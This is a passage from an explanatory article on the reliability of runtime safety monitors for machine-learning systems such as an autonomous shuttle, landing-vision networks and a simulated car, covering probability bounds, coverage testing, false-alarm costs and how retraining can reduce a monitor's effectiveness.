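The formula assumes that the two fail independently within each kind of situation, so both fail there with probability θA × θB. The overall probability that both fail is the average of this product over all situations, which equals the average of θA times the average of θB, plus the covariance of θA and θB.

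In the following example, 1 per cent of situations are hard for both the network and the monitor.

| Situations | Share of all situations | Network fails | Monitor misses | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.00001% |
| Hard | 1% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Average | | 0.11% | 0.60% | 0.05% |

Out of a million situations, the network fails in 1,099 and the monitor would miss the danger in 5,990. Multiplying the two rates gives 6.6 joint failures in a million. They actually fail together in 500, about 76 times as many, because 91 per cent of the network's failures happen in hard situations, where the monitor misses half. The monitor therefore misses 46 per cent of the network's failures, although it misses only 0.6 per cent of dangers overall.

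The covariance can also be negative. Suppose dusk is hard for the network and heavy spray is hard for the monitor, and each makes up 1 per cent of situations, with no overlap. The average failure rates are the same as before, but the network and the monitor both fail in only 1.6 situations in a million. The average rates alone are therefore not enough to distinguish this monitor from the one that misses 46 per cent of the network's failures.

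Even 500 in a million may be too low, because the example assumes that the network and the monitor fail independently within the hard situations. If all the network's failures there were in the half that the monitor misses, both would fail 1,000 times in a million. Engineers can look for this pattern by dividing the hard situations further, for instance by clothing and distance, but each group then contains fewer failures to count.

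### A monitor that may be perfect

The covariance is difficult to estimate, but Littlewood and Rushby found a way to do without it if the monitor is very simple. The idea came from the British nuclear power station Sizewell B. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler. Either system could shut down the reactor.

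An assessor might believe that something so simple contains no design faults at all, and estimate the probability that this belief is wrong. For the shuttle, the argument runs as follows:

1. The shuttle hits somebody only if both the network and the monitor fail.
2. A perfect monitor never fails, so a collision requires an imperfect one.
3. Nobody knows how an imperfect monitor would behave, so the assessor assumes the worst, that it fails whenever the network does.
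4. The probability of a collision is then at most the probability that the network fails *and* the monitor is imperfect.
5. A program either contains a fault or doesn't, whatever the situation. A difficult situation therefore makes the network more likely to fail without making the monitor more likely to be imperfect, so the assessor can multiply the two probabilities.

The result is

P(both fail) ≤ pA × P(monitor is not perfect).

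If the shuttle's network fails in 1,099 situations in a million and the braking program has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault, both fail in at most 11 situations in a million. Multiplying these probabilities is valid because the second is the chance that the program contains a fault, not the chance that it fails in a given situation. The program may be more likely to fail at dusk than at noon, but the chance that it contains a fault doesn't depend on the time of day.

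The probability of imperfection is a degree of belief. An assessor can estimate it by imagining all the programs that comparable teams might write for the same task and judging what fraction would contain a fault. Simplicity, a formal proof and tests without failure all support a low estimate, and Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. If the monitor fails even once in the final tests, the engineers can no longer claim it is perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby would have them replace it entirely.

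The assessor must also allow for causes that would make both the main system and the monitor fail, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. If C is the probability of such a cause, the bound becomes C + (1 − C) × pA × P(monitor is not perfect). In an example from the paper, C is 1 in 100,000, the main system fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and the monitor has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, which gives a total of about 2 in 100,000. Even a perfect monitor would only halve this figure, because C would remain. British assessors commonly refuse to accept claims that any system's probability of failure is below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, partly because they always have some doubt about such causes.

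### What a perfect monitor can still miss

"Perfect" means that the program never violates the critical safety properties. A valid proof of correctness doesn't guarantee this, because it shows only that the program meets its specification, which may be wrong.

A monitor is perfect only relative to the property it checks. The shuttle's program is perfect if it always brakes when the scanner reports a distance below the switching distance, even if the scanner's readings are wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat how well the property matches the real danger as a question of reliability, since the match varies from one situation to the next. A proof of the braking program does not show how often the scanner misses dark clothing, so engineers have to measure that, and the covariance matters here too.

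On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, but a monitor treated rates that high as implausible readings from a faulty data connection and triggered a reset. The monitor met its specification, so a proof that its code was correct wouldn't have prevented the reset.

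On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge was giving the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby, who suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms, would instead have monitored how fuel was distributed among the tanks. That could have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

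### Adding the cost of false alarms

A monitor that can stop a machine also creates a new risk, that of stopping it needlessly. Littlewood and Rushby add the two risks together:

risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + FA × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + FB × P₂).

The first half covers missed detections, each of which causes harm c₁. FA is the rate of dangerous network failures, and P₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting them. M₁ is the rate of missed failures that come from parts the network and monitor share. The second half covers false alarms in the same way, with FB as the rate at which an imperfect monitor would raise them.

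The shuttle's designer also has to count the scanner's mistakes. Suppose the network heads for a person once in 1,000 hours. The scanner misses 1 per cent of these people, the braking program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and a shared cause makes both the network and the monitor fail once in a million hours. The shuttle then hits somebody at most 12 times per million hours, compared with 1,000 times without the monitor. The scanner's misses account for 10 of the 12, so further work on proving the program correct would remove little of the remaining risk.

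Suppose the monitor also makes a needless emergency stop once in 20 hours, and 1 in 10,000 of these stops seriously injures a standing passenger. These stops would add five serious injuries per million hours. If dirt on the scanner raised needless stops to one an hour, they would seriously injure 100 passengers per million hours, more than eight times the number of people the shuttle hits.

Littlewood and Rushby conclude that, for missed detections, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect is usually low enough. For false alarms, a designer might need that chance to be as low as 1 in a million if an unnecessary intervention is dangerous, as it was on Flight 903. Extensive testing without a false alarm can relax this requirement, because it is evidence that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise one.

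### Allowing for an assessor's doubts

The bound assumes that the assessor knows both probabilities. In practice, the assessor is uncertain about both, and doubts about one often come with doubts about the other. For example, an assessor who sees the network fail in testing may wonder whether anybody understood the requirements, and then trust the monitor less too.

Suppose the assessor considers two cases equally likely. If the company understood the site well, the network fails in 1 situation out of 10,000 and the monitor has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect. If it didn't, the figures are 19 out of 10,000 and 19 per cent. The averages are 1 in 1,000 and 10 per cent, and their product is 100 in a million. Multiplying within each case and then averaging gives 181 in a million.

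Littlewood and Povyakalo found a rule that needs no assumption about how the doubts are related. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the assessor is 95 per cent confident that the network fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90 per cent confident that the monitor's chance of being imperfect is below 1 in 10,000, the claims multiply to 1 in 100 million. The doubts of 5 and 10 per cent add up to 15 per cent, so the assessor can be at least 85 per cent confident in the 1 in 100 million figure.

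It's also hard to become confident through testing that a program is perfect. A program that passes a million tests may be perfect, or it may fail once in a billion demands. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work which found that if an assessor starts with very limited beliefs, even infinitely many successful tests may not increase confidence in perfection.

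They therefore replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*, which means that the probability of failure on demand is at most some tiny number ε. The designer chooses ε so that a failure is unlikely during the system's whole life. A reactor protection system might face 100 demands in 50 years, so for a 99 per cent chance of no failures, ε should be about 1 in 10,000. If pB is now the probability that the monitor is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

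P(both fail) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

The first term covers a quasi-perfect monitor, which fails with probability at most ε. The second covers any other monitor, which is again assumed to fail whenever the network does.

The usefulness of this bound depends heavily on what the assessor can state. In one example, ε is 1 in 10 million. The assessor is 95 per cent confident that the main system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and 95 per cent confident that pB is below 1 in 100. The average probability of failure could still be as high as 5 per cent, because both systems might be useless in the remaining 5 per cent of cases. If the assessor is also certain that the main system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands and that pB is no more than 1 in 10, the limit falls to about 5 in a million.

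Zhao and colleagues also calculated how failure-free tests reduce pB under two sets of assumptions. The first set is loosely based on Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which 6 of the 27 programs never failed, and gives a 22 per cent chance of perfection before testing. The second gives a 90 per cent chance. In both, ε is 1 in a million.

| Tests without failure | Highest pB, starting from 22% | Highest pB, starting from 90% |
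|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 74% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 0.014% | 0.00013% |

The tests achieve little until their number greatly exceeds 1/ε. Ten million tests would be impossible for a reactor or for a shuttle with real workers in front of it, but a computer that runs a short braking program through 1,000 simulated situations per second finishes ten million in under three hours. However, the simulated situations have to occur in realistic proportions, and the result applies only to the program, not to the scanner.

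### How many failures a test needs

To measure coverage, engineers count how many of the *network's failures* the monitor misses. Tests of the monitor in ordinary situations do not measure this. In the earlier example, the monitor would seem excellent in such a test because it would miss only about three of 500 randomly chosen situations with a person, but it would miss about 228 of 500 network failures.

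The number of network failures in a test limits how low a miss rate it can demonstrate for the monitor. Suppose the monitor catches all 30 failures in a test. If its true miss rate were 10 per cent, it would do so with a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. The test therefore rules out a miss rate of 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but not one of 9 per cent. If a monitor catches all n failures, its miss rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, at the same confidence.

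The table applies this calculation to the bands of IEC 61508. The bands themselves don't suit networks, but they are convenient targets.

| Coverage to show at 95% confidence | Failures needed with no miss | Failures needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

If the shuttle's network steers toward a person once every 1,000 hours, observing 299 such failures would take about 299,000 hours, or 34 years of continuous driving. Engineers therefore have to collect most of them in simulation or by running the network on recordings made while something else was driving.

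Testers can also stage failures, for example by making the shuttle ignore a dummy on the road. But if they place the dummy at random, they measure the monitor's average miss rate across all situations, which is 0.6 per cent, instead of its miss rate for the network's actual failures, which is 46 per cent. To estimate the second rate, they can test the monitor separately in each kind of situation and weight each result by the share of the network's failures that occur there. In the example, 91 per cent of the failures are in hard situations and 9 per cent in easy ones, so the miss rate is 0.91 × 50 + 0.09 × 0.1, or about 46 per cent.

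The failures in the sample should also be independent. Thirty video frames of the same kneeling worker are closer to one failure than to thirty, so engineers should count separate encounters, ideally with different people, places and weather.

False alarms are easier to measure because safe driving is plentiful. If the check runs for 300 hours without a false alarm, the same rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that false alarms happen less than about once in 100 hours.

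### Safety gained, hazard left and availability lost

Coverage doesn't show how much a monitor interferes with the machine's work. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that together give a fuller picture:

- *Safety gain* is how much safer the machine is with the monitor than without it.
- *Residual hazard* is how much less safe the monitored machine is than one with a perfect network.
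- *Availability cost* is how much of its normal work the machine loses because of the monitor.

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored network. To calculate the measures, engineers have to decide what counts as harm and what counts as useful work, and that choice can change the result completely.

Guerin and colleagues demonstrated this in a driving simulator. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and a trained network must detect the person so that the car brakes. The monitor uses two simple checks, stopping the car if the image has too little contrast, as in fog, or if detected objects appear implausibly from one frame to the next. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and glare, and scored the monitor in two ways.

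| What the score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor catches about three-quarters of detection errors with few false alarms, but it prevents only half of the accidents and cuts the car's driving time by 80 per cent. Even a low false-alarm rate can greatly reduce driving time because one false alarm ends the run in this simulation. If each frame had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 89 per cent of runs with 220 frames would end early. The accident figures are also uncertain because only about 15 per cent of the 53 runs, or eight, had accidents. If the monitor prevented four of these, the true share of accidents it prevents could be anywhere from about 16 to 84 per cent.

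In another of their tests, a drone has to choose a place for an emergency landing, and a monitor rejects places that look unsafe. The monitor removes about 80 per cent of the hazard when it is scored on individual places, but only about a third when it is scored on where the drone finally lands, and in some cases it makes the landing more dangerous. If the monitor rejects every good place, the drone opens a parachute and comes down wherever it happens to be. A false alarm can therefore be a safety problem when the fallback is risky.

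### Monitors for vision-based landing

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applied these three measures to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The paper tested one conventional monitor and two that learn from data. The conventional monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within fixed limits, such as a roll angle of no more than 10 degrees. One learned monitor compares each image's properties, such as brightness, with those of the training images, and the other looks for unusual values inside the network.

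The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network hadn't been trained on. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all images, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors left | Correct outputs rejected | Share of errors caught | Share of images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position and attitude limits | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 23% | 20.5% |
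| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 20% | 19.1% |
| Values inside the network | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 20% | 10.6% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 48% | 40.8% |

Rejecting a fifth of the images at random would catch about a fifth of the errors. The conventional monitor did hardly better than chance in this test, because the network was right on 78 per cent of the images outside the limits and 80 per cent of those inside. Only the monitor that examines the network's internal values clearly beat chance, and it is also the monitor that depends most on the network it checks.

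Operating limits are still useful because they keep an aircraft out of conditions the network wasn't designed for, some of which may be far worse than those in the test. The limits tested also covered only position and attitude, because the images came without weather data. But a designer can't claim coverage for a limit merely because it is reasonable and easy to verify. Comparing a monitor with random rejection is a quick way to check whether it provides any information about the network's errors.

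Dario and colleagues then degraded the images with blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness. The position data stayed the same, so the conventional monitor couldn't have detected the change. With slight noise, the monitor of image properties caught every error, but it did so by rejecting 99.8 per cent of the images, although the network was still right on 68 per cent. With moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught only 16 per cent of the errors. The paper concludes that monitors like these reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

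The shuttle's scanner has a better chance because it measures the danger directly, whereas a check of position limits or image brightness only indicates that the network might be wrong.

### When retraining makes the vehicle less safe

Measuring a monitor's coverage once isn't enough if engineers continue to train the network. In the example with easy and hard situations, suppose retraining eliminates every failure in easy situations but raises the failure rate in hard ones from 10 to 10.5 per cent. The network now fails in 1,050 situations in a million, down from 1,099. But the monitor still misses half of the failures in hard situations, so joint failures rise from 500 to 525 in a million, and the shuttle is more dangerous even though the network fails less often.

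Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a driving simulator. They trained a neural controller to drive a car through a town and saved five versions as training progressed. The monitor, which stayed the same throughout, was a conventional program that measured obstacles with a LiDAR and triggered emergency braking.

Each version faced 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points with four levels of traffic and four random variations. The experimenters first let the controller drive alone until it crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the same drive with the monitor and let it brake only during the last 2 s before the crash. This showed whether the monitor could have prevented that crash, and it also kept false alarms from causing crashes.

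| Traffic | Controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Version 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Version 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Version 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Version 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

With twice as many vehicles, version 5 crashed 26 per cent less often than version 2 without the monitor, but 18 per cent more often when both versions had it. The monitored car also did worse with version 5 at the other three traffic levels. Version 5 had apparently learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, so a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones the monitor couldn't prevent.

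With the monitor, the crash rate is the controller's own crash rate times (1 − coverage), so an update is safe only if this product does not rise. When coverage falls from 75 to 60 per cent, the share of crashes that get past the monitor rises from 25 to 40 per cent. The controller's own crash rate then has to fall by at least 37.5 per cent to keep the car as safe as before, but it fell by only 26 per cent.

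An engineer who measured the coverage with version 2 and reused it for version 5 would have seriously underestimated the crash rate. Averaged over all traffic levels, this calculation predicts 0.107 crashes per km, which is 39 per cent below the car's actual rate of 0.174.

The simulated car crashed every few kilometres, far more often than any real car. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, and don't claim that their figures apply to real vehicles. Nobody knows yet how common it is in mature systems, but a safety argument can't rest on the assumption that it won't happen. The effect also differs from people's over-reliance on more reliable automation, because it came from a change in the mix of failures the monitor received, not from a loss of attention.

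### What to measure again after an update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to assess the controller and the monitor together after every change to the controller. They can still reuse some earlier evidence. The proof of the shuttle's braking rule and the estimated probability that the program is perfect both remain valid after the controller is retrained. Tests of how well the scanner detects a dummy in dark clothing at dusk remain valid too, as long as the scanner and its program stay the same.

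What changes is how often the network brings the shuttle into situations where the monitor is weak. The designer therefore has to repeat these measurements:

| Measurement | Why retraining can change it | How to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The network's failures in each kind of situation | Fixing some failures can cause others | Run the new network on the old test set and on new recordings |
| Coverage | The new network fails in different situations | Test the monitor on the new network's failures |
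| False alarms | The network may drive closer to obstacles and trigger more stops | Count needless stops in normal driving |
| Collisions with the monitor active | A safer network can still make the shuttle less safe | Run the old and new versions through the same situations |

Engineers need failures from the current network to measure the monitor's coverage. If they retrain the network on 299 failures that the monitor caught, the new network may avoid all of them, and its remaining failures may be ones that nobody has tested the monitor on. The old failures are still useful for checking that a change to the monitor's software hasn't made it worse.

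The comparison in the last row is the most direct, but it needs a lot of data. Engineers would need to test each version in about 13 million situations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise from 500 to 525 joint failures in a million. Testing both versions in the same situations reduces this number, because only situations in which their results differ provide information. A larger deterioration, like the 18 per cent in the simulation, is much easier to detect.

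For small changes, examining the failures that the monitor misses can be more useful than counting them. If most involve low objects, the designer can add a scanner closer to the ground, which also helps with every later version of the network.

The required number of failures also limits how often a company can responsibly update its network. If it collects only 29 new failures between updates and the monitor catches them all, it can claim 90 per cent coverage for the new version, but not 99 per cent. A company that needs 99 per cent has to update less often or find more failures in simulation. Until it has enough failures, it can keep the old version in service or run the new one at a lower speed.
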